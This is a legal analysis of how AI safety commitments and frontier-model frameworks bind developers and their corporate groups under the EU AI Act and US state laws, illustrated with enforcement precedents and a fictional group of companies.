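| Express power to reopen the case after a breach | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine stated for a breach | 10% of turnover | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (the lower for smaller companies) | None stated |
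| Daily penalties for a continuing breach | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a binding commitment. The Commission had sent Microsoft formal objections in January 2009 to its practice of supplying the Internet Explorer browser with Windows. Microsoft offered to show European users a screen for choosing between competing browsers, and the Commission made this offer binding for five years in December 2009. In May 2011 the screen stopped appearing on some computers after an update to Windows 7. Microsoft, which blamed a technical error, didn't correct the fault until July 2012, by which time about 15 million users had missed the screen.

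The Commission only had to show that Microsoft had promised a browser choice screen and that the screen was missing. It did not have to prove that supplying the browser with Windows harmed competition. A binding commitment on AI safety would be useful mainly because the Commission could likewise compare the provider's conduct with a specific text, without having to prove how dangerous the model was.

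The case also shows the weakness of letting a company monitor itself. When Microsoft reported on its own compliance to the Commission in December 2011, it believed it was still distributing the screen as required. The failure lasted 14 months, although anyone who installed the updated Windows could have noticed it. Outsiders could not easily notice a missing safeguard inside an AI company, so a commitment would need an independent monitor or regular access for the AI Office.

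Under the DSA, a company's offer can become binding within months. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it without first assessing the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission made that offer binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case. It could move fast because TikTok only promised to stop doing something. A promise to build an effective safeguard would take longer to negotiate, since the two sides would have to agree on how to test it.

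### Enforcement since August 2026

When the European Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had already spent a year receiving information from providers and discussing with them how to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

A procedural regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give access to their models, how the European Commission selects independent experts, and how proceedings open and close. It also covers confidential information and time limits. The regulation's opening article links these rules to evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101, but does not mention commitments under Article 93(3).

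The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is probably closer to the events.

Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

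The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can send a "simple request" that a company is free to ignore. Article 91 contains no such option for models. A provider must supply what the Commission requests and can be fined if it doesn't.

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or made any provider's commitments binding. Four months of enforcement is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Commission has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.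 In his view, an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

Politics may also affect how the Commission uses its powers. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Researchers and campaigners, by contrast, wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to use their powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

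Outsiders have few ways to start a case. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers. It has opened a complaints tool for the public, but Help Net Security notes that the tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider, and employees and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Lab's customers might be able to complain about Lab, but someone who lives near a laboratory where a criminal could misuse Lab's model could not use either channel.

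Consumer organisations may also be able to sue, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of EU laws they can enforce through collective actions in national courts. An organisation would first have to persuade the court that a breach of Article 55 harmed consumers' collective interests and that the Commission's exclusive powers did not bar its claim.

### How one promise could become binding

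Suppose Lab has signed the Code, has an annual turnover of €2 billion, and promises in its framework: "If a model passes our biological threshold, we will not release it until our safeguards are in place." It releases a new model in the EU after concluding that the model is below the threshold.

The scientific panel doubts that conclusion and alerts the AI Office. The Commission requests Lab's test results, which cover only some of the relevant tasks. The AI Office then evaluates the model and finds that it crosses the threshold and that Lab's filter lets through 40 of 500 dangerous requests. These findings give the Commission grounds to ask for stronger safeguards or a withdrawal. Before the Commission asks, the AI Office opens a structured dialogue.

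Lab would rather keep control of the solution than receive a request to withdraw its model, so it offers commitments. Its original sentence leaves too much to Lab's own judgement, so a better version might read:

- Lab will suspend access to the model in the EU within 48 hours of the decision.
- Lab will restore access only after an evaluator acceptable to the AI Office has repeated the test and the filter has blocked at least 495 of the 500 requests.
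- Lab will have the test repeated every three months, and after any change to the model or the filter, and will send the full results to the AI Office within five days.
- If the filter falls below 495, Lab will suspend access again within 48 hours.
- These commitments will last for two years unless the Commission agrees to end them earlier.

The Commission adopts a decision under Article 93(3) making Lab's commitments binding. A month later, Lab's board deletes the original promise from its framework. The Code allows the board to do this if it explains why, but the deletion doesn't affect the Commission's decision. Lab now needs the Commission's agreement to be released from the duty.

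If a later test blocks only 470 requests and Lab keeps the model available, the AI Office can see the breach in the results. The Commission would then face the gap in Article 101. Its safest course would be to treat the failed test as proof that Lab had not mitigated a systemic risk under Article 55 and seek a fine of up to €60 million. The Commission could avoid some of the dispute by having Lab accept in the commitments that a result below 495 means the risk is not adequately mitigated. That concession would not bind a court, but Lab would find it hard to argue the opposite.

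The decision would name Lab alone. If Overseas took a copy of the model, removed the filter and used it outside the EU, Lab could reply that it had promised only to control access within the EU. To prevent this, the Commission could also ask Lab, before closing the case, to commit not to give the model to any affiliate that has not accepted the same safeguards.

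## Which companies in a group are bound by a framework?

The US state laws place the duty to follow a framework on the company that trained the model, while the EU AI Act places its duties on the company that puts the model on the EU market. Neither regime binds the rest of a corporate group merely because the companies share an owner. A parent or sister company can still become liable, depending on what it did, how the group is organised and which country's courts hear the case.

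### Affiliates count toward the threshold but do not owe the duty

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both, directly or through intermediaries. The act uses the term only to add affiliates' revenue to a developer's own when applying the $500 million threshold for large developers.

Suppose that Lab, in the fictional group, earned $40 million last year and Sales earned $480 million. Their combined revenue of $520 million makes Lab a large frontier developer. Sales and Parent have never trained a frontier model, so neither is a frontier developer. A group therefore cannot escape the duty by putting its researchers in a company with little revenue, but it may be able to do so by moving risky work to a company that has never trained a model.

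SB 53's ban on false statements and its special protection for whistleblowers also apply only to frontier developers. If Parent falsely told the public that Lab had followed its framework, the attorney general would have to use general deception law against Parent. A safety specialist whom Parent employs and lends to Lab might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law if Parent retaliated.

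Lab can, however, make itself answerable for its affiliates through the wording of its framework. If the framework promises that every company in the group will test the models it modifies, and Overseas does not test one it has modified, Lab has broken its framework, but Overseas owes no penalty.

SB 53 does not define "control", so it is unclear when a minority shareholder becomes an affiliate. A draft federal statute by Dean W. Ball would treat a company as in control if it holds 25% of the voting interests, can appoint most of the governing body or has a controlling influence in some other way. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business after the October 2025 restructuring, so it might meet that test if its shares carried proportional votes. OpenAI passes California's revenue threshold on its own, whether or not Microsoft is an affiliate. The question would matter more for a developer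 with modest revenue and a minority shareholder with high revenue.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York uses the same definitions of an affiliate and a developer, but it also defines a "person". The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) includes individuals, corporations and any "group of persons acting in concert". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the same phrase, but the governor signed a later version. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, as the other two states do.

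New York's attorney general could use those words to argue that Parent, Lab and Overseas jointly trained a model and are together one "person" that owes the duty. The argument would be strong if Parent paid for the training, Overseas supplied the computers and Lab's staff ran the work. It would be weaker if the companies only shared an owner, because the definition of an affiliate treats each company in a group as a separate person. The legislature also would not have needed to add affiliates' revenue if a whole group automatically counted as one developer.

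New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose who owns them. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Illinois has the same ownership thresholds but requires renewal every year. The penalty in both states is $1,000 for each day without a proper statement.

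These disclosures help an official trace ownership upwards. If Parent is publicly traded, Lab's statement will name it, but need not mention Sales or Overseas. The official will therefore learn who could give Lab orders, but not which other companies have copies of its models. New York's regulator could perhaps require that information itself. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows it to consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and a list of affiliates holding model weights would seem to qualify.

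The same New York text preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for harm. Lab could blame Overseas for an injury, but this would not help it much against a penalty for breaking its framework, because the attorney general does not have to prove an injury.

In Illinois, the annual auditor must examine whether senior staff have the authority to make the developer, its employees and its contractors comply. The engrossed text of this requirement does not mention affiliates. An auditor could treat Overseas as a contractor if Overseas works for Lab under a contract, but would have less reason to inspect Overseas if it uses the model for its own research.

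### Who is the provider in the EU?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties for general-purpose models apply only to providers that place a model on the Union market. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a company that did none of the training can still be the provider if it had the model developed and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

In a group where Lab trains and Sales sells, the answer depends on the contracts and the branding:

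- **Lab supplies Sales with a finished model, and Sales resells it as Lab's product.** Lab is the provider, and Sales only distributes the model.
- **Sales pays Lab to develop a model and sells it under its own name.** Sales is the provider, because it had the model developed.
- **Parent owns the brand, directs Lab's work and has Sales offer the model as Parent's product.** Parent is probably the provider, for the same reason.

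The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support the first two answers. They do not deal specifically with corporate groups, so the third is an inference from the definition. When several organisations develop a model together, the guidelines suggest that the coordinator will usually be the provider, depending on the facts. The Commission could apply the same approach to a group in which no single company does all the work. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement. A court could read the definition differently.

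A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it. A US group might choose its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary would keep documents and answer the AI Office's questions, but this role would not make it the provider.

A group can easily get these roles wrong when it signs the Code of Practice. If Lab signs but the contracts make Sales the provider, Sales owes the duties under Article 55 without having made the promises in the Code. Sales would need to sign as well, or show that it relies on Lab's framework and can make Lab follow it.

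### Whose turnover sets the fine?

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but "turnover" could refer to that of one company or of its whole group. If Lab has a turnover of €2 billion and the group as a whole has €20 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million if only Lab's turnover counts and €600 million if the group's does. The difference could be greater for a research company with little revenue of its own. With a turnover of €100 million, Lab would face a maximum of €15 million if only its own turnover counted.

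Privacy law offers the closest precedent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps fines at a percentage of the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that EU competition law uses for an economic unit that may consist of several companies. In *ILVA* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term means the same in the GDPR. Danish prosecutors had sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner from a furniture chain, taking account of its group's turnover, but a lower court had imposed 100,000 kroner because the case was only against the chain. The Court agreed with the prosecutors that the maximum fine is based on the group's turnover, though the actual fine must still be proportionate.

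The Commission could argue that the AI Act should work the same way, since a cap based on one small subsidiary would not deter a rich group. But an introductory recital to the GDPR expressly refers to the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", and the AI Act has no equivalent. Article 99, which covers other breaches of the act, uses the word "undertaking", whereas Article 101 refers only to the "provider". A company would argue that lawmakers chose the narrower word deliberately. The group-wide maximum is plausible but uncertain until a court decides.

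### Four events inside one group

The table applies both regimes to the fictional group. Answers are marked "settled" if they follow from the legal text or well-established general law, and "inference" if a court could reasonably disagree. The table assumes that Lab trained the model and is its EU provider. It splits the last event in two because merging a company and moving its models have different effects.

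| Event | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lab gives the model weights to Overseas | Inference: this is internal use, not deployment | Settled: the transfer alone does not put the model on the EU market. Inference: Lab must still address any risk it creates in the EU |
| Overseas fine-tunes the model | Inference: Overseas does not become a developer if it uses little computing power of its own | Inference, based on the guidelines: Overseas becomes a provider only after a large modification and only if it puts the result on the EU market |
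| Parent orders Lab to ignore its framework | Settled: Lab is in breach. Inference: Parent is liable only if it took part in the training or the breach | Settled: Lab still owes its duties. Inference: Parent's turnover may raise the maximum fine |
| Lab merges into another company | Settled: the surviving company inherits Lab's liabilities | Settled in general company law, though the effect on a fine may depend on the facts |
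| Lab's models move to a new company | Inference: the new company may owe no framework duty until it trains a model | Inference: the new company becomes the provider if it offers a model under its own name |

**Passing the weights to Overseas.** SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a "third party" but does not define that term. Overseas could be a third party because it is a separate legal person and the legislature did not exclude affiliates from the definition. Giving it the weights would then count as deployment, and Lab would have to publish its transparency report before or when it hands them over. But businesses do not usually call a sister company under the same control a third party, and the act has separate rules for a developer's internal use of its models. Even if Overseas is a third party, the act excludes transfers whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate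 the model, which would cover fine-tuning. Illinois's engrossed text adds research to that exclusion.

If Overseas is not a third party, then its use of the model is internal, and Lab should include that use when it assesses the risks of internal use and sends summaries to the state. A court could base this reading on SB 53's instruction to interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes. Otherwise, the transfer would fall under neither the third-party rules nor the internal-use rules, and the public and the state would receive no risk assessment.

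SB 53 requires a framework to describe security practices aimed at unauthorised transfers of weights. These practices would not stop a transfer that Lab's management has approved, unless the framework set conditions for sharing weights with affiliates.

Lab's duties under Article 55 continue if it sells the original model in the EU. If Overseas stored its copy on poorly protected computers and a thief could use it against people in Europe, the Commission could argue that Lab had failed to control the risk.

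**Fine-tuning by Overseas.** The definition of a frontier developer in California's SB 53 covers a person that "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model. Suppose that Lab used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and Overseas fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁴, 1% as much. If only Overseas's own computing counts, it is far below the threshold. But SB 53 also counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's total. The attorney general could therefore add Lab's operations to Overseas's and treat Overseas as a frontier developer from its first day of fine-tuning. Overseas would then also be a large developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts, and would need its own framework.

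The first reading fits the words "the person has used" better and avoids treating every business that slightly adapts a frontier model as a frontier developer. But a company can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to the danger.

The EU guidelines have the same weakness. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that they cover when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. Their indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original computing power, which would be 10²⁶ operations for Lab's model. Overseas is far below that. However, the guidelines treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the original model. If Overseas fine-tunes the model for Lab, Lab must therefore cover the changes in its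 own risk assessment. This is harder to argue if Overseas works for itself.

Location is a further obstacle to applying the state laws to Overseas. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. But Overseas uses its modified model only internally. New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a modified model that never leaves Overseas's own computers abroad.

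If Parent tells Lab to skip a promised test and Lab obeys, Lab has broken its framework. None of the state laws exempts a developer for following its owner's instructions. Lab's directors, whom Parent appoints, could lawfully have rewritten the framework instead.

Holding Parent liable is harder. The definition of a frontier developer includes a person that "initiated the training" of a model. If Parent approved the training run, paid for it and supplied the computers, the attorney general could argue that Parent is a developer alongside Lab. The attorney general could also make the untested argument that breaking a framework is an unlawful business practice, and try to show that Parent personally took part.

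**Merging Lab or moving its models.** When one US company merges into another, the survivor takes over its debts and duties by law. The survivor would therefore owe any penalties Lab already owed, and a court would probably also treat it as the person that trained Lab's models. Selling Lab's shares would not raise this question, because Lab would remain the same legal person with a different owner.

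In a transfer of assets, by contrast, the buyer does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), California's Supreme Court listed four exceptions: the buyer agreed to take them on, the deal amounts to a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the parties made the transfer fraudulently to escape the seller's debts. If Lab moved all its models and staff to a new company, NewCo, and kept only its old contracts, NewCo might well count as a continuation of Lab. The court also added an exception for defective products, and allowed a man who had fallen from a ladder to sue the company that had bought the ladder maker's business and continued to make the same product.

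Those rules deal mainly with Lab's past liabilities. They do not clearly require NewCo to follow a framework in future, since NewCo has not trained anything. Lab is still a developer because it once trained a frontier model, but its framework has to cover only its own frontier models, and it no longer owns any. This gap would probably close when NewCo began training its next model with enough computing power. NewCo would then need a framework even if it had earned nothing the year before, because its affiliates' revenue would count.

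Under an early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act, a person that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its developer, provided that the seller kept none of those rights. The 2026 act omits this rule and requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes. The statement would alert the regulator to the transfer but would not bind NewCo to Lab's framework.

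### When can a US court hold the parent liable?

US courts can ignore the separation between companies in exceptional cases, which is called *piercing the corporate veil*. California courts require that the companies have such a unity of interest and ownership that they no longer have separate personalities, and that it would be unfair to treat the conduct as that of one company alone. In *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000), a California appeal court mentioned signs such as mixed funds, shared offices and employees, and the use of one company as a mere shell for another, but stressed that piercing the veil is an extreme remedy. Courts in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, generally require fraud or a similar injustice.

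A group with proper accounts, adequate funding and real boards is therefore fairly safe. The attorney general would have a much better case against Parent if it emptied Lab's bank account whenever a penalty was due. Parent's liability will rarely matter to a rich group when the penalty is $1 million. It matters more for compensation after a catastrophe, when the victims may need assets that only Parent has.

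California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made the rule stricter for AI companies. It would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably designed their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. An early version of the RAISE Act had an almost identical clause.

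Neither SB 53 nor the 2026 RAISE Act has such a clause, but both preserve remedies under existing law, so courts can still use the ordinary doctrine. The abandoned clause would have missed many groups. A company that set up a subsidiary for tax reasons, or to attract investors, would not have met the first condition, even if the structure later made it harder to collect money.

A parent can also be liable for its own conduct, without piercing the veil. In the leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted CPC International to help pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that had belonged to its subsidiary. Under the federal law on contaminated sites, anyone who "operated" a polluting facility could have to pay. The Supreme Court held that CPC was not an operator merely because it owned and supervised the subsidiary, but would be one if it had itself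 managed or directed the plant's operations related to pollution.

The Court distinguished normal oversight from running the plant. A parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. Sharing directors and officers with the subsidiary does not by itself make the parent liable either, because courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they handle its business. The Court was more concerned about a CPC employee who held no post at the subsidiary but played a prominent part in its environmental decisions, and it sent the case back so that his role could be examined more closely.

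An AI group could face the same questions. Sundar Pichai heads both Google LLC and Alphabet, so a court would start by presuming that he acts for Google when he decides whether to release a Google model. Alphabet would face a greater risk of liability if one of its managers who had no role at Google ordered a dangerous release. In the fictional group, Parent would not be liable merely because it wrote a general safety policy for Lab. But if Parent's own staff decided which tests Lab could skip, and that caused harm, Parent could be liable for their actions. *Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it does not make Parent a developer under SB 53, but a court could use its reasoning in a negligence claim.

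### Can EU law treat the group as one?

EU competition law goes much further than US company law. It applies to undertakings, and the Court of Justice treats a parent and subsidiary as one undertaking if the subsidiary does not decide independently how to behave on the market. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Commission had fined a Dutch parent jointly with its subsidiaries for a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The parent argued that the subsidiaries had run their own affairs. The Court held that if a parent owns all the shares in a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent actually exercises decisive influence over it, unless the parent proves otherwise. The Commission does not need to show that the parent knew about the cartel.

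In *Sumal* (2021), the Court extended the idea to a subsidiary's liability for its parent's infringement. The Commission had fined Daimler for its part in a cartel among truck makers. Sumal, a Spanish company that had bought two trucks, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary instead of Daimler. The Court allowed such a claim if the parent and subsidiary form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement. Selling the trucks that the cartel had made more expensive would provide that link.

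Competition law also makes it difficult to escape liability by restructuring. In *Skanska* (2019), several companies had taken over the business of members of a Finnish asphalt cartel and then dissolved those members. The Court held that the companies continuing the business could be liable to a city that had overpaid for road works.

If these rules applied to AI safety, the Commission could presume that Parent was responsible for Lab, and moving the models to NewCo would do little to avoid liability. Someone with a claim against Parent might be able to sue Sales, which sells the model in question. Overseas would be harder to sue, since *Sumal* involved a parent and its subsidiary, and Overseas might have no business connected with the breach.

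Not all of this is likely to carry over to the AI Act, because the Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person", whereas the competition cases rest on the word "undertaking". The privacy cases suggest that a court might use the group's turnover without making the whole group liable. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice used the concept of an undertaking to calculate the maximum fine, but the company that controlled the use of the data remained the one liable for the breach. By analogy, the Commission could base Lab's fine on Parent's turnover but would still have to address the decision to Lab. Parent would then pay only if it chose to support Lab or if national law made it responsible for Lab's debts.

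### A parent that publishes a safety policy for the whole group

English negligence law gives a parent's published policies more weight than *Bestfoods* does. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued in London over pollution from a copper mine, naming both the Zambian company that ran the mine and its parent, Vedanta. Vedanta argued that it had merely published general environmental standards and checked that its subsidiaries met them. The UK Supreme Court allowed the claim to continue because the villagers had an arguable case that Vedanta owed them a duty of care.

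The Court did not make parents automatically responsible for their subsidiaries. It asked how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the management of the activity that caused the harm. A group-wide policy can lead to a duty in three main ways:

- The policy itself contains a dangerous mistake, and the subsidiary follows it.
- The parent takes active steps to make the subsidiary follow the policy, such as training, supervision and enforcement.
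- The parent publicly claims to supervise and control its subsidiaries in this way, even if it does not.

In the third situation, the parent's failure to act can itself be the breach. The parent has said publicly that it was in charge of safety, so it may not be able to defend itself by proving that it did nothing.

Two years later, the Supreme Court applied the same approach in *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021). More than 40,000 people from two Nigerian communities sued Shell's Nigerian subsidiary and its parent over oil spills they blamed on pipelines the subsidiary ran. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent, partly because it thought that setting uniform standards across a group did not amount to control. The Supreme Court disagreed and rejected any general rule that group policies cannot create a duty. It treated internal documents as important because they could show how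 Shell actually made decisions about safety.

A safety framework can contain the sort of statement that matters in these cases. Suppose Parent publishes a document called "Our Group's Frontier Safety Framework" that includes the sentence "We review every high-risk model in the group and stop any company from using one without safeguards." Overseas removes the safeguards from its copy of a model, and a criminal steals that copy and uses it in an attack that injures people in England. The injured people could argue that Parent took on the task of controlling the group's models and carelessly failed to do it. They would not need to show that Parent trained the model or that Overseas had agreed to the framework.

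The framework's wording affects which companies are exposed to liability. If Lab publishes the framework and writes only about its own work, the victims have much less evidence to use against Parent. If Lab uses the group's name without Parent's authority, the victims must first connect Parent to the statement. Lab could take on a duty itself if it actually supervised safety at Overseas, because the English test depends on what a company does rather than on share ownership. But Lab has no legal power to give orders to Overseas, its sister company, so it would need Parent's support to supervise safety there.

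This route has serious limits. In both cases the Supreme Court decided only that the claims were arguable, not that either parent had negligently caused the harm. Victims would also face the usual difficulty of proving causation in negligence, especially where a criminal directly caused the harm. A US parent might dispute whether an English court should hear the case, and a US court could follow *Bestfoods* and treat the policy as normal oversight.

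Parent can reduce its legal exposure in advance by stating in writing that each subsidiary is solely responsible for its own safety. This statement would weaken a claim based on what Parent had told the public, but it would not protect Parent if Parent's own staff were making the decisions. It would also leave the group's framework without a company that promises to make the others follow it.

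## Can a group bind itself through charters, contracts or a deal with an attorney general?

A parent company can promise that every company in its group will follow one safety framework. It can make that promise in a charter, a contract within the group, or an agreement with a public authority. The group's owners usually control the charter and the contract, so they can undo both. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is harder to undo because it ends only if the state consents.

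### What a charter can fix

A charter, called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, is the document a company files with a state to come into existence. A Delaware charter may restrict what directors can do and give certain shares special powers. In the fictional group, Lab's charter could forbid its board from weakening the safety framework without the consent of whoever holds a special share. A court could set aside a decision that broke this rule.

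Customers and members of the public could not bring that case, because a charter governs relations between a company, its directors and its shareholders. Parent is Lab's only shareholder, so Parent alone could enforce the clause, and it could also vote to delete it. The clause would constrain Lab more effectively if an independent body held the special share. Even then it would restrict only Lab, and Overseas would need a similar clause in its own charter.

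Directors of Delaware public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, but they owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

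Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion. Two per cent of that is about $17 billion, so few people could sue before a listing. Afterwards, $2 million of shares would be enough. The shareholders would still probably lose if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision.

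Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. In Delaware, a simple majority of the voting shares can drop it unless the charter requires a larger majority.

### Directors' duty to oversee critical risks

In 2015 listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim continue. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was critical to its business. According to the complaint, its board had no food-safety committee, no rule that managers must report food-safety problems to it and no regular time to discuss them. The directors argued that managers had dealt with regulators and inspections, but the court held that the board itself had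 to make an effort to oversee food safety.

Under *Marchand* and earlier cases, directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting critical risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. A shareholder has to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving poor judgement. A developer's board will therefore usually avoid liability if it has a safety committee that meets and reads its reports, even if the committee makes a terrible decision. Fan and Nguyen consider making such a committee mandatory for AI start-ups in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*.

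The state AI laws make this duty more useful. Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of law than for misjudging a business risk, and in California a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. If Lab's board had no way to find out whether staff followed the framework, a shareholder could compare it with Blue Bell's. But the shareholder would sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company, not to people harmed by a model.

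In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must run it in the interests of its parent and the parent's shareholders. If Parent owns all of Lab and wants a weaker framework, Lab's directors can adopt one without breaching their duties to Lab, though they may not knowingly make Lab break the law.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

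Anthropic tried to solve the problem of owner control by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said the trustees would hold a separate class of stock with the power to elect and remove some directors, increasing over time to a majority of the board.

The trust is a *purpose trust*, which exists to advance a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee. According to Anthropic's announcement, this one can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the percentage required.

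The trustees can therefore influence the Responsible Scaling Policy but have no legal claim if Anthropic breaches it. They could replace directors who ignored the policy, and some Risk Reports need their approval. But neither they nor the public can ask a court to make Anthropic run a test promised in the policy. The trustees' power also extends only to Anthropic's own board. If a subsidiary misused a model, they would have to persuade that board to intervene, or elect one that would.

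### DeepMind's attempt to bind Google

DeepMind's founders wanted binding limits on a parent that would own all the shares. They agreed to sell their London company to Google in 2014 on condition that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's technology. The magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board legal control of any artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) that DeepMind created. Google never announced who sat on the board.

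The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021.

DeepMind's founders had a strong position in 2014 because they could refuse to sell. By 2021 they needed the consent of an owner that also funded the company. In 2019 a company in Google's group had waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A contract between DeepMind and Google alone would have had a similar weakness, because the same parent controlled both and could have had them amend it. An intra-group promise needs someone outside the group who can object to a change.

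### How charity law gave two states leverage over OpenAI

OpenAI had such an outsider because it began as a charity. It incorporated in Delaware in 2015, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there, even if they incorporated elsewhere.

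In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which other nonprofits and labour leaders joined, accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed, after talks with both attorneys general, to keep the nonprofit in control.

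The attorneys general could have challenged the new plan in court, and OpenAI's $40 billion funding round could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025. Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware had hired her own lawyers and financial advisers to examine the deal. On 28 October 2025, she issued a Statement of No Objection on condition that OpenAI accept a set of commitments. Bonta had reached agreement with OpenAI on nearly identical terms the day before.

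### Which companies the memorandum binds

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that has since become the OpenAI Foundation. It uses "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", but does not make those subsidiaries parties. A lawyer at OpenAI OpCo, one of the operating companies, signed for the nonprofit alone.

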